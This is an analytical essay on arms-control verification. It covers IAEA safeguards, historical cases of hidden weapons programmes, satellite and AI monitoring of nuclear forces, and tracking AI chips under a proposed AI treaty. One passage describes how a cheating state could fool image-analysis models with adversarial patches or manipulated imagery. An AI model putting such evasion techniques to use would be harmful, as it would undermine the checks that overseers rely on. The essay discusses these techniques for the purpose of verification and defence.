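In a large plant, measurement error can hide the loss of a significant quantity. The IAEA expects the accounts of a plutonium reprocessing plant to have a standard error of about 1 per cent. If the plant handles 800 kilograms a year, that is 8 kilograms, which is one significant quantity. If inspectors set their alarm so that error alone would trigger it only one year in twenty, they would have to ignore any shortfall below about 13 kilograms, and a state that diverted 8 kilograms would have only about a one-in-four chance of setting it off. Inspectors therefore also rely on seals and cameras, which can show that somebody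 moved material even when the loss is too small to detect by measurement.

The agency also sets timeliness goals for detecting a diversion, based on how long a state would need to turn each material into metal parts for a bomb. The IAEA estimates that this would take 7 to 10 days for highly enriched uranium or plutonium that is already metal, 1 to 3 weeks for pure compounds of either, 1 to 3 months for material in used reactor fuel, and 3 to 12 months for low-enriched uranium. These estimates assume that the state has already built and tested everything else it needs. For highly enriched uranium, the goal is detection within one month.

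Environmental samples can reveal what a plant has been doing even if its nuclear material accounts balance. Inspectors wipe surfaces with a cloth, and a laboratory measures the isotopes in single particles of dust. In January 2023, samples from Fordow in Iran contained uranium particles enriched to 83.7 per cent, although Iran had declared a maximum of 60 per cent. Iran blamed unintended fluctuations. Such dust is hard to clean up completely, but inspectors have to get into the building to collect it.

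### Iraq before 1991

Iraq joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and in the 1980s inspectors regularly visited its nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. From 1982, Iraqi scientists at the centre were secretly learning to enrich uranium. Davis and Kay, who inspected the programme after the Gulf War, estimate in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* (1992) that it employed 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers and may have cost $5–10 billion.

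Inspectors missed Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme partly because of their rules. The IAEA checked the nuclear material that Iraq had declared and did not search the rest of the site. It could demand a special inspection elsewhere but had never done so, and no member state gave it a reason to do so in Iraq. Its directors also had a policy of not working with intelligence agencies. The IAEA wrote in 1992 that it had seen press speculation about secret activities but had no hard information.

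Intelligence agencies missed the programme too, because they were looking for the wrong technology. Iraq's main method was electromagnetic separation, in which a magnet bends a beam of uranium ions and the lighter uranium-235 follows a tighter curve. The United States had used such machines, called calutrons, for its first bombs and then abandoned them as slow and inefficient. American analysts assumed that Iraq would prefer centrifuges, according to the Wisconsin Project's *U.S. Is Building Up a Picture of Vast Iraqi Atom Program*. Iraq had cheap electricity to spare and improved the old design with modern electronics. To avoid suspicion, it ordered the magnets' iron cores from Europe as rough castings and finished them at home.

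The main plant, at Tarmiya, was visible from above but had no air defences or rings of fences. During the war, American analysts thought it might be for centrifuges or missiles. A US aircraft diverted from another mission happened to hit its largest building with a few rockets. Reconnaissance then showed hundreds of people removing equipment, which convinced the Americans that the site was important. They destroyed it and an identical complex in northern Iraq, still without knowing what it was for.

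The ceasefire terms gave UN and IAEA teams the right to inspect any site in Iraq. While the first team was in the country in May 1991, an Iraqi engineer defected and described a huge electromagnetic separation project. Aerial and satellite images showed Iraqis repeatedly burying, digging up and moving large metal discs. On 23 June inspectors reached a military base where Iraq was keeping the equipment. Guards kept them out for three days, and by then the base was empty.

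On 28 June the inspectors tried again at another base, this time without notice. The guards again refused to let them in, but some of the team climbed a water tower and saw about 100 trucks leaving through the back. Other inspectors drove around the base, caught up with the convoy and photographed it while Iraqi security men shot at them. Iraq then admitted to the programme.

Davis and Kay judged that Iraq had been 18 to 30 months from having enough material for a bomb. That may be too short, because the enrichment plant at Tarmiya had only 8 of its planned 70 separators working, and they had produced about 600 grams of uranium enriched to an average of only 4 per cent. According to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium*, large amounts of highly enriched uranium were expected by the mid-1990s. On either estimate,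 the programme was discovered before Iraq had enough material for a bomb, but the discovery depended on Saddam Hussein invading Kuwait and losing the war that followed.

Even with these powers, inspectors took another four years to learn that Iraq had pursued a faster route to a bomb. After General Hussein Kamel, who had overseen the weapons programmes, defected in August 1995, Iraqi officials told the IAEA about a crash programme they had begun soon after the invasion of Kuwait. Iraq planned to extract highly enriched uranium from reactor fuel already under safeguards. Inspectors checked that fuel only about twice a year, so Iraq hoped to use it between visits.

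### The Additional Protocol

Iraq's case led the IAEA to begin a review in 1993 of how it could check that states' declarations were complete. Some measures were possible under its existing powers. The others needed each state's consent, and in 1997 they became the Additional Protocol, an extra agreement that a state can sign with the agency.

The protocol requires a state to declare its nuclear material and much else, including uranium mines, factories that make centrifuge parts, research that uses no nuclear material, and every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can visit these places at 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already on the site, and take environmental samples. They still cannot go anywhere they like, but they no longer need a diplomatic confrontation to see a suspicious building. If the agency finds no sign of diversion or of undeclared activity anywhere in the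 country, it can draw the "broader conclusion" that all of the state's nuclear material is in peaceful use.

The agency also searches for clues outside the official declarations. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) describes a database that collects news, scientific papers, social media posts and company announcements twice a day. An AI system ranks each item by likely relevance, and an analyst confirms or discards it. The agency compares these items with the state's reports and the inspectors' findings.

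Baker found no known major failures where the protocol was in force, whereas the older system repeatedly missed undeclared sites. However, this record depends partly on which states sign. North Korea and Syria never brought the protocol into force. Iran applied it voluntarily from 2003 to 2006, and again under the 2015 nuclear deal until February 2021. Because the protocol has mostly operated in countries that had no weapons programme to hide, its record is weak evidence of how well it would detect a state determined to cheat.

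### North Korea, Iran and Syria

In 1992 North Korea told the IAEA that it had separated plutonium only once, about 90 grams in 1990. Inspectors took samples from the equipment and the waste. Plutonium slowly decays into americium, and the ratio of the two showed that North Korea had separated plutonium on several occasions, beginning in 1989. The waste did not match the declared plutonium either. American satellite photographs then showed that North Korea had disguised two buildings that probably held more waste. The IAEA demanded a special inspection of the buildings in February 1993, and North Korea announced the next month that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

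The inspectors' best piece of detection was in North Korea. Within months of starting work, they showed that its plutonium declaration was false, though they could not say how much plutonium was missing. The discovery did not stop North Korea from building a bomb. A 1994 deal froze its plutonium production for eight years but then collapsed, and North Korea tested a bomb in 2006.

Iran began working secretly on centrifuges in 1985. In August 2002 an exiled opposition group announced that Iran was building a secret nuclear site at Natanz. Many people suspect that a foreign intelligence service gave the group its information. Inspectors who visited in February 2003 found a plant designed for about 50,000 centrifuges. Building it in secret was not necessarily a violation, because the rule then in force required Iran to give design details only 180 days before nuclear material arrived. Clearer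 violations emerged later. Iran refurbished a workshop in Tehran before letting inspectors take samples there, but they still found particles of enriched uranium. Iran admitted it had tested centrifuges there.

Iran built a smaller plant under a mountain at Fordow, near Qom. In September 2009 it told the IAEA about the site, apparently because it had learned that Western governments already knew. The American, British and French leaders announced the discovery four days later, but have never fully explained how their agencies found it. The plant was to hold about 3,000 centrifuges, too few to fuel a power station but enough to make material for a bomb. It did not begin enriching uranium until more than two years later.

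Syria built its reactor in the desert near the Euphrates. American analysts had noticed it on satellite images but couldn't tell its purpose, because Syria had hidden the reactor's shape under false walls and a false roof. In early 2007 Israel obtained photographs of the inside, reportedly from a Syrian official's computer. They showed a reactor much like the one North Korea used to make plutonium. Israel bombed the Syrian reactor that September, shortly before it could start operating, and Syria cleared the site. The IAEA learned of the reactor only after the attack. Its inspectors found uranium particles at the site in 2008, and in 2011 the agency concluded that the building had very likely been a reactor.

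### Chemical and biological weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has its own inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). States had to declare their stocks and destroy them while inspectors watched. They declared about 72,000 tonnes, and the United States destroyed the last of it in July 2023. No other treaty has eliminated so many declared weapons under inspection.

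Undeclared stocks have been a much greater problem. After Muammar Gaddafi fell in 2011, Libya's new government reported chemical weapons he had not declared. Russia finished destroying its declared stock in 2017, but the following year Britain accused it of using Novichok, a nerve agent Russia had never declared, in an attempted murder in Salisbury. Any member of the convention can demand a challenge inspection of a suspicious site in another member state, but none ever has.

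Syria joined the convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus, and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries helped to remove and destroy. From 2014, inspectors found traces of nerve agents at places where Syria had declared none, and Syria repeatedly changed its account. In April 2017 government forces used sarin in Khan Shaykhun, killing more than 80 people. The OPCW had known for years that the declaration was incomplete, but it could not find the missing weapons or force Syria to hand them over. After Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, the OPCW said there could be more than 100 sites to examine, several times the number Assad had declared.

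The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no inspectorate. The Soviet Union helped to draft it and was breaking it from the start. Biopreparat, a Soviet organisation that posed as a civilian drugs and vaccines business, employed tens of thousands of people. Many of them worked on weapons using diseases such as anthrax, plague and smallpox. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet Union blamed bad meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible.

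In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain and described the programme. British and American experts visited four of its sites in 1991, but their hosts cleaned the laboratories beforehand and denied that the programme existed. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, defected to the United States in 1992 and showed that Pasechnik had known only part of the programme. President Boris Yeltsin admitted that year that a programme had existed. Russia has never opened its military biological laboratories to foreign inspectors.

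Biological weapons are harder to verify than nuclear ones because inspectors have no equivalent of a significant quantity of nuclear material to count. A laboratory can grow a large stock of bacteria from a tiny sample, using the same tanks it uses for vaccines, and destroy the stock within hours. Governments spent six years negotiating an inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention, until the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that inspectors would miss cheats and expose the secrets of American drug companies and defence laboratories.

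### South Africa's bombs

South Africa had not yet joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty when it built its bombs, so it did not violate the treaty. In 1977 a Soviet satellite photographed shafts that South Africa had drilled in the Kalahari desert for a nuclear test. The Soviet Union told the United States, and South Africa abandoned the site under pressure from several governments. But it built six bombs over the next decade. It dismantled them before joining the treaty in 1991, and President F. W. de Klerk disclosed them in March 1993.

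The IAEA then had to check that South Africa had declared all its highly enriched uranium. Inspectors used years of operating records to work out how much its enrichment plant could have produced and compared that with the declared stock. They also examined the dismantled equipment, interviewed staff and visited former weapons sites, and found no reason to doubt the declaration. The method was much the same as in North Korea, but it succeeded in South Africa because the government wanted the inspectors to believe its declaration and let them follow up every discrepancy.

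### Iraq's missing weapons in 2003

In October 2002 American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. Iraq had in fact ended all three programmes in the 1990s. It had destroyed many of its weapons secretly in 1991 and kept poor records, so it couldn't prove they were gone.

The evidence for the American judgement was weak. An Iraqi defector in Germany, code-named Curveball, described mobile germ-weapon laboratories that he later admitted inventing. The CIA thought that aluminium tubes Iraq had bought were for centrifuges, but experts at the US Energy Department correctly thought they suited artillery rockets. Documents about a sale of uranium from Niger were forged. Analysts had underestimated Iraq before 1991, and now they tended to read gaps in the evidence as signs of successful concealment.

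Inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002. By 7 March 2003 the IAEA had made 218 inspections at 141 sites, and it told the UN Security Council that it had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. It also reported that the Niger documents were fake. The United States and its allies invaded two weeks later. The war and the violence that followed killed well over 100,000 people.

David Kay, one of the two inspectors who described Iraq's hidden programme in 1992, led the American search for weapons after the invasion. In January 2004 he told the Senate that almost everyone, including himself, had been wrong about Iraq's weapons. In 2008 the Senate Intelligence Committee found that some of the Bush administration's claims about Iraq had no basis in intelligence, according to a chronology by NTI.

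The inspectors were right about Iraq, but they could not prove that it had no weapons, and the American government had already decided how to treat the remaining doubt. An earlier inspection did settle a false alarm. American analysts thought a tunnel complex at Kumchang-ri in North Korea, visible on satellite images, might contain a secret reactor. North Korea let American experts visit in May 1999, after a promise of food aid, and they found empty tunnels.

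### Who made the discoveries?

Human sources first revealed four of the eight programmes in the table: the Soviet and Iraqi defectors, the Iranian exiles and whoever obtained the photographs in Syria. Inspectors exposed two, North Korea's plutonium and the gaps in Syria's chemical declaration. A satellite exposed South Africa's, although it found a test site and not the bombs. Only a few governments know what first revealed Fordow. Libya would be a fifth case of exposure by human sources, since American and British spies uncovered its secret centrifuge purchases in 2003 by infiltrating the smuggling network that supplied them.

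These counts are rough, because most discoveries needed several kinds of evidence. The Iraqi engineer's story might have remained a rumour without inspectors at the gate and pictures of the trucks. Governments also hide their sources, and may credit an exile group or a satellite to protect a spy. Informants were behind the best discoveries, but also the worst error, which came from another defector, Curveball.

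Like the INF Treaty's record, these cases include only what was discovered, so they cannot be used to calculate a probability of detection. They may also exaggerate the value of informants, because a project with 27,000 workers has many potential defectors, while one with 50 may have none and never be discovered. But the table also leaves out governments that decided against a secret programme because they expected inspectors to find it.

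### Iran since the inspectors lost access

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations, and Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit the plant on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites that morning. The United States joined the bombing on 22 June. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors, and Iran passed a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

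Inspectors returned to some undamaged sites that autumn, and by February 2026 they had visited every undamaged site except a power station in the early stages of construction, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026). Iran did not let them into any of the bombed sites. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked again, and inspections stopped. Inspectors have since visited only the Bushehr nuclear power station, in June and September. In September the IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in 20 years, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. The four Western powers behind the referral said the board had delayed it for more than a year to give Iran time to cooperate, according to the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards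 Agreement in Iran* (2026).

The most urgent question is what has happened to Iran's highly enriched uranium. The IAEA estimates in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026) that Iran had 440.9 kilograms enriched to as much as 60 per cent on 13 June 2025, of which the agency had verified all but 8 kilograms. At 60 per cent, that stock contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities. Inspectors should check it every month, but by December 2026 they had not seen it for almost 18 months.

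The IAEA has instead used commercial satellite images, which have been good at showing damage. Within days of the February attack, the agency could see that bombs had hit the entrance buildings at Natanz, and in late March it saw severe damage to a plant that makes heavy water for reactors. In October its director general, Rafael Grossi, said there was no sign of Iran repairing or rebuilding the damaged sites, according to Asharq Al-Awsat, a London-based Arabic newspaper.

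Satellites have also provided some evidence about where the uranium is. An image from 9 June 2025, four days before the war, shows a truck carrying 18 blue containers into a tunnel at Isfahan. Grossi told the Associated Press, in an interview reported by the Greek news site Enikos, that the containers probably held highly enriched uranium and were probably still there. According to the Croatian site tportal, he had earlier put the amount stored at Isfahan at slightly over 200 kilograms and said that satellite monitoring had shown no movements suggesting its removal. This evidence is reasonable but not conclusive, because a few trucks of that size could move the whole stock, perhaps between satellite passes or through an entrance that nobody was watching.

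In January 2026 Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso (*New Activity at the Esfahan Nuclear Complex*, 2026) saw more vehicles on the road and fresh soil over two of the three tunnel entrances. They thought Iran was probably moving things in rather than out, but could not tell what was happening underground. The IAEA also saw traffic there, and activity at Natanz and Fordow, but said it could not confirm the purpose without access. In June Iran was collapsing tunnels and laying mines at the entrances, according to a CNN report summarised by Crissy (*Iran seals uranium stockpiles, complicating US transfer plans*, 2026). This would make the uranium stockpiles harder for anyone to remove and for inspectors to count.

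Satellites cannot count centrifuges either. The IAEA had lost track of Iran's centrifuges long before the war, because since February 2021 Iran had kept inspectors out of the workshops that make them. Iran has also declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan without saying exactly where it is. Diplomats believe it is in the tunnels, but in November 2026 the agency still did not know its location or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

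The Western powers accuse Iran of stonewalling and say that no technical obstacle prevents inspectors from returning, according to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (2026). Iran says it will not open the damaged sites until the war ends permanently and the United States meets its other demands. On 29 November its nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said that the IAEA could not demand inspections while refusing to condemn the attacks, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026). He added that Iran had built its underground sites because of the threat of American and Israeli attack.

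## Can satellites and AI do the work of inspectors in weapons treaties?

Russia has shown no sign of readmitting American inspectors since New START expired, so some arms control specialists want the two countries to limit their nuclear forces without inspections. In *Inspections without Inspectors*, a report for the Federation of American Scientists, Morić and Korda (2025) propose that both sides keep to the treaty's limits and check each other by satellite, with AI systems doing much of the counting. They call this "cooperative technical means". National technical means require only that the other side not interfere, whereas cooperative means also require its help, such as opening a missile silo when a satellite is due to pass overhead.

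Recent experience gives the idea some support. In January 2025, nearly five years after the last New START inspection, the State Department had high confidence that Russia had not gone far above the treaty's limits. But the American compliance report for 2024, quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, said that Russia may have slightly exceeded the warhead limit for part of the year. American intelligence could apparently rule out a large violation but not a small one, which may be good enough by Nitze's standard. However, the analysts had spies and intercepted messages as well as satellites, and their inspection records are going out of date.

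### How the checks would work

The two governments would first exchange lists of their missiles, launchers and bombers, with locations, and notify each other of changes. Satellites would then watch the listed sites with two kinds of sensor. Optical cameras give the sharpest pictures but need daylight and a clear sky. Synthetic aperture radar sends out microwave pulses and builds an image from the echoes, so it also works at night and through cloud.

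Radar satellites would image an air base in any weather, and an AI system would identify the types of aircraft in each image and count the nuclear bombers. When the sky cleared, the system would direct an optical satellite to photograph a code painted on each bomber. Analysts would compare the codes with a shared database, much as New START's inspectors did with the identifiers on missiles.

Inspecting missiles by satellite would require more help from the host. The inspecting side would name a time and a silo or a submarine in port, and the host would open the hatch for the satellite. Mobile launchers usually sit in garages, so the host would mark them and bring them outside. Under New START, the host had an hour to lock down the base after an inspection was announced, and Russia often used that time to drive launchers out. A remote inspection would have the same weakness unless satellites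 were already watching the gates.

Between these displays, analysts would look for unexpected activity using coherent change detection, which compares two radar images taken from the same orbit. Radar records both the strength of each echo and its phase, or position in the wave cycle. If a truck has disturbed the ground, the phases in the two images no longer match, even where a photograph would show no change. The IAEA already uses this method to look for undeclared activity at nuclear sites. Morić and Korda suggest covering the roads at warhead stores with compacted sand, or laying metal chains across them, so that trucks leave clearer traces. AI software would flag unusual changes for people to examine.

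A joint commission, like the one that served New START, would discuss anything suspicious. Commercial images would be useful there because a government can share them without revealing what its spy satellites can do.

### How well does AI read the evidence?

New missile silos are among the easiest things to find. A silo for an American Minuteman missile is about 24 metres deep, and digging one produces about 1,100 cubic metres of earth. *Eyes in the Sky* (Korda, 2026) describes how Korda's colleague Hans Kristensen matched a Chinese television clip to satellite images of a missile training area, where inflatable domes protected the silos from the weather and hid them from satellites. The domes were so distinctive that independent researchers could search for them elsewhere, and in 2021 they found, within a month, three fields in northern China with room for 320 silos.

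These discoveries relied on human detective work, but AI can make such searches much faster once people know what to look for. In 2017, researchers at the University of Missouri trained a neural network to find surface-to-air missile sites and ran it over about 90,000 square kilometres of south-eastern China. Analysts reviewing its suggestions took 42 minutes, against about 60 hours for a search by eye, and were about as accurate, at roughly 90 per cent. But such sites often have a distinctive layout, and their builders had not tried to fool a neural network.

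A search of a whole country also produces many false alarms. Suppose an analyst divides China's 9.6 million square kilometres into one-kilometre squares, of which 100 contain new silos. A detector that finds 90 per cent of the silos and wrongly flags one empty square in a thousand would give 90 correct alerts and about 9,600 false ones. One person spending a minute on each alert could check them all in about four weeks. This is manageable because a glance is usually enough to dismiss a false alarm such as a quarry, but it would be unworkable if every alert required a visit or a diplomatic protest. The same detector checking 200 declared sites every day would raise a false alarm only about once every five days.

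Counting large aircraft at a known base should be easier still. Morić and Korda give an example in which an algorithm detected and classified aeroplanes and helicopters in 2020 radar images of Dyagilevo, a Russian air base. This shows that the method can work, but a test at one base is too small to give an error rate for a treaty.

AI could also help review footage from the IAEA's cameras inside nuclear plants. A camera that takes a picture every five minutes produces about 105,000 a year, nearly all showing nothing happening. Software can discard most of them and leave inspectors with the few in which, say, a crane moves a container of used fuel. If the move takes an hour, it appears in 12 pictures, so a model that misses one picture in ten will probably still catch it, provided its errors are independent. They may not be, because a failed lamp or a badly placed crate could spoil all 12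 pictures. Error rates from real plants are scarce, partly because the IAEA keeps the footage confidential.

Seismologists can better measure how well their software works, because analysts have reviewed years of signals by hand and developers can check the software's results against theirs. In 2013, a team that included the computer scientist Stuart Russell reported on NET-VISA, a program that finds the set of events that best explains the signals the test-ban network's stations did and did not record. It missed about 60 per cent fewer events than the network's existing automatic system, and found some that the analysts had missed. Most of these events are earthquakes, though, and detecting an event does not identify its cause. In the dispute over Lop Nur, both sides accept that something shook the ground, and better detection would not by itself establish whether it was a bomb.

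### Counting warheads from space

Counting launchers is no longer enough, because each country could add hundreds of warheads to its existing missiles without building new silos. Satellites would first have to show whether a silo holds a missile. The best commercial images that Morić and Korda examined show details about 30 centimetres across. In one, five bumps inside a submarine's open tubes could be either missile canisters or covers to keep the water out. American spy satellites are about three times sharper, as outside analysts worked out after President Trump published a secret photograph of an Iranian launch site in 2019. That is probably sharp enough to tell a full silo from an empty one, unless the host country has put an inflatable dummy inside.

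Satellites could also catch a crew loading a missile into its silo, which takes about 12 hours for Russia's large SS-18 and requires cranes and other heavy vehicles. The crew could not hide this work between passes if a suitable satellite passed at least every 12 hours. However, a crew adding warheads to a missile already in its silo could claim to be doing maintenance, and only an unusual amount of such work would look suspicious.

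To count the warheads, the inspecting side would choose a missile, and the host would remove the missile's nose cover while a satellite passed overhead. A warhead's outer casing is roughly half a metre wide at the base, or about five pixels across in the sharpest spy-satellite images and fewer than two in commercial images with 30-centimetre resolution. For now, this check would probably need spy satellites, whose pictures governments are reluctant to share.

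Each side could make more checks remotely than in person, because no inspectors would have to be flown in and escorted. If a country had put extra warheads on one missile in fifty, New START's ten yearly visits would have had an 18 per cent chance of finding one. Fifty remote checks would raise that to 64 per cent, but only if the host could not remove the extra warheads first. New START inspectors kept the front section in sight while the crew moved it, whereas a satellite sees the site for only a few minutes. The host would therefore need enough time to open the missile but too little to alter it.

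A satellite also cannot tell a nuclear warhead from a decoy, but the inspecting side could count every object as a warhead and treat the total as a maximum. A host gains nothing by presenting a decoy as a warhead, because the decoy would count against its own limit.

The two countries could avoid opening missiles by assigning each type a fixed number of warheads, as START did. But this method can greatly overstate the size of a force. The United States has about 400 Minuteman missiles with one warhead each, and some could carry three. Assigning three to every Minuteman would raise the count from about 400 warheads to 1,200, and the United States would have to give up other weapons to stay under a limit of 1,550.

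Stored warheads are even harder to monitor by satellite. Russia has between 1,000 and 2,000 shorter-range nuclear weapons and the United States has about 200, and New START did not limit any of them. Change detection can show that a truck has visited a bunker but not what it carried. Morić and Korda accept that satellites would often miss the transfer of a few weapons. Under their plan, inspectors would first visit sites where a country says it has no shorter-range weapons, and satellites would monitor those sites once the inspectors had confirmed this.

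### Can AI tell a warhead from a decoy?

To determine whether an object is a nuclear warhead, inspectors have to measure its radiation at close range, but a detailed measurement can also reveal the warhead's design. Some proposed methods compare the object with a template, a warhead that both sides accept as genuine. But inspectors have to trust that it is, and they can use it to check only warheads of the same design.

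*Verification Technical Scheme for Deep Learning Algorithm* (Lyu, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) proposes replacing the template with a neural network. The team works at the China Institute of Atomic Energy, a state nuclear laboratory. In their scheme, inspectors aim neutrons at the object, and any uranium-235 inside it splits and releases more neutrons. These pass through a plastic wall with 400 holes and reach a grid of detectors. The host has plugged many of the holes in a secret, random pattern. The wall scrambles the readings, which would otherwise show the object's round shape, but an object with enough weapons-grade uranium still produces more neutrons than one without. The network learns this difference from a large library of simulated examples labelled "real" or "fake".

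The team did all of this in computer simulation, without measuring a real warhead. Its published example contains 12 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium. In one fake, the uranium was only 49 per cent enriched, and another fake was missing 4 kilograms. Both gave visibly weaker signals, but the paper gives no error rate for the network. The Star's *China unveils world's first AI nuke inspector* (2025) reported "extremely high accuracy" without a number. The system was not the first of its kind, since *Homomorphic inference of deep neural networks for zero-knowledge verification of nuclear warheads* (Turturica and Iancu, 2023) had already proposed using neural networks for this purpose.

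The network in effect tests whether an object contains enough weapons-grade uranium for a chain reaction. It also classifies loose pieces with the same mass and enrichment as a warhead's core as "real". Lyu and colleagues see this as a success, because it suggests that the network has not learned the warhead's shape. But under a disarmament treaty, a country could hand over loose uranium and keep the warhead. Under a limit on warhead numbers, a country might instead try to disguise a real warhead as a decoy by adding material that absorbs neutrons. The scheme is also designed for uranium, while many modern warheads have plutonium cores.

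Secrecy makes the training hard to trust. The team also tested other warhead designs but could not publish them, so outsiders cannot judge how closely they resemble real weapons. In an actual treaty, the network might fail to recognise the host's designs if they were kept out of the training data, but supplying them might give away the secrets that the wall is supposed to protect. Lyu and colleagues suggest that the two sides build the simulations and train the network together from the host's declared data, then seal the software before the inspection. This would guard against later tampering but not against a false declaration.

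Real measurements would be a better test. *Demonstration and Concept of Operations for a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Passive Imaging Measurement* (Sweany, Marleau and colleagues, 2025) reports some from a different imaging system that also hides an object's shape. That system correctly accepted one object and rejected another. According to The Star, the Chinese team has yet to persuade its military that the team's system would not leak secrets, or to persuade other countries to use it.

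### Scarce examples, deception and disputed models

Satellite analysis has a milder form of the training problem. Neural networks usually need many examples, and there are few sites of the kinds that treaties limit. Even for civilian nuclear power plants, which are large and publicly known, *Generating Synthetic Satellite Imagery With Deep-Learning Text-to-Image Models (2024)* had only 202 usable images of 185 plants, so it trained other models to generate artificial ones. Artificial images can add variety, but they cannot show what a secret Chinese or Russian design looks like. American silo doors slide sideways while Russian ones lift like hatches, so a model trained on one might miss the other. A model with this weakness can still score well if the test uses new pictures of sites from its training data, because it may recognise the place.

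A state that cheats would also try to fool the AI model that analyses satellite images. *The emerging AI battlespace* (He, 2026) discusses such threats. One is the adversarial patch, a printed pattern that looks harmless to a person but makes a model overlook the object beneath it. A patch designed to fool an optical model would probably not also fool radar, so using both sensors makes deception harder. Korda warns of another danger, manipulated satellite images. Governments can protect themselves by taking their own images or buying them from several companies.

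The two sides would then have to decide whose model to trust. If each used its own, Russia would have no reason to accept an accusation based on an American model it could not examine. If they shared one, a side that wanted to cheat could test its camouflage on the shared model until the model failed to detect what was hidden. The best arrangement is probably for each side to search with its own secret models and bring only the images to the joint commission, where people would decide what they show. The silo dispute of 1973 ended in much this way. The method fails when the evidence comes from a spy or a secret satellite, as it may have with the 9M729.

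### What AI can replace

Satellites and AI can replace inspectors for counting silos, bombers and submarines and for watching declared sites for new construction, and they already did some of this better than occasional visits. AI could also take over the routine part of reviewing camera footage and sorting seismic signals, but people would still need to examine whatever it flagged. Satellites and AI can only partly replace inspectors for counting warheads on missiles, because the count depends on the host displaying them honestly. AI can help inspectors check stored warheads and tell warheads from decoys, but someone still has to bring an instrument to the object.

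The limits of satellites and AI are clearest at biological laboratories. In September 2025 President Trump promised the UN an AI verification system for the Biological Weapons Convention "that everyone can trust" (Fluegel 2025, *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*). But a satellite image shows the same roof whether the tanks below it hold vaccine or anthrax. AI could compare a country's declarations with its scientific papers and equipment purchases, much as the IAEA does for nuclear programmes, and suggest where to ask questions, but it cannot give anyone the right to enter the building. The Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* similarly argues that AI cannot create a verification regime that the convention's members have not agreed to.

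Nuclear arms control has the same problem. Morić and Korda hoped that an informal arrangement would be easier to reach than a treaty. But in February 2026, Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov said it was hard to imagine an informal extension of New START's limits, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). The Shenzhen summit in November produced a promise of dialogue on nuclear risks but no timetable or arms control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

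## Could a state hide a large AI project from its rivals?

A large AI project is harder to disguise than a germ-weapons laboratory, which can look like any other building. Developers train a leading AI model on many thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. They keep the chips in data centres, and companies and governments are spending tens to hundreds of billions of dollars on the largest of these, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

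Google has an AI data centre in Omaha, Nebraska. *Google Omaha*, an entry in the research group Epoch AI's directory of data centres, puts its compute at about 199,000 H100-equivalents, its power at 237 megawatts and its cost at $9 billion. Compute is the processing capacity used to train and run AI systems, and an H100-equivalent is the compute of one Nvidia H100 chip. Epoch AI converts other chips into this unit by comparing their rated speeds in 8-bit arithmetic, according to its *AI Chip Users Documentation*. As a rule of thumb, 10,000 H100-equivalents draw about 10 megawatts.

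A large AI project leaves traces at every stage. Its owner has to buy chips from one of a few suppliers, put up buildings, connect them to a power supply and hire skilled staff. Nearly all the electricity turns into heat, so the site needs large cooling equipment, which usually stands outdoors where satellites can photograph it.

No treaty limits AI development, but several groups have proposed one because they fear that more powerful AI systems could cause a catastrophe. Most of the proposals work by controlling chips. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compare eight of these proposals and divide compliance checks into three tasks: tracking new chips as they leave the factory, monitoring known data centres, and looking for hidden ones. They find that the search for hidden sites is the most likely to fail, and that the proposals cover it in less detail than the monitoring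 of known sites.

### Counting the chips

Only a few companies can make the parts of an advanced AI chip. The Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC in Taiwan produces almost all the most advanced processors and dominates the packaging step that joins them to their memory. Three firms make that memory. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that inspectors at these plants could follow every new chip to a registered data centre, and that governments could halt production if the tracking failed. They also think a factory for such chips would currently be too large and complex to build in secret.

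This seems right for chips that depend on TSMC. But China also makes AI chips in its own factories, and the United States could count those only if China let inspectors in. Koopmanschap and Barten do not analyze how the two countries would check each other's enforcement.

Tracking new chips also does not account for the millions already sold. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips, or about 78 per cent, to the companies that own them. Epoch AI attributes 1.1 million of the other 4.5 million to China in general and the rest to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that researchers could trace many of these too, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for, and they treat that number as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden project. This limit is loose, because a million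 H100-equivalents would fill five sites like the one in Omaha.

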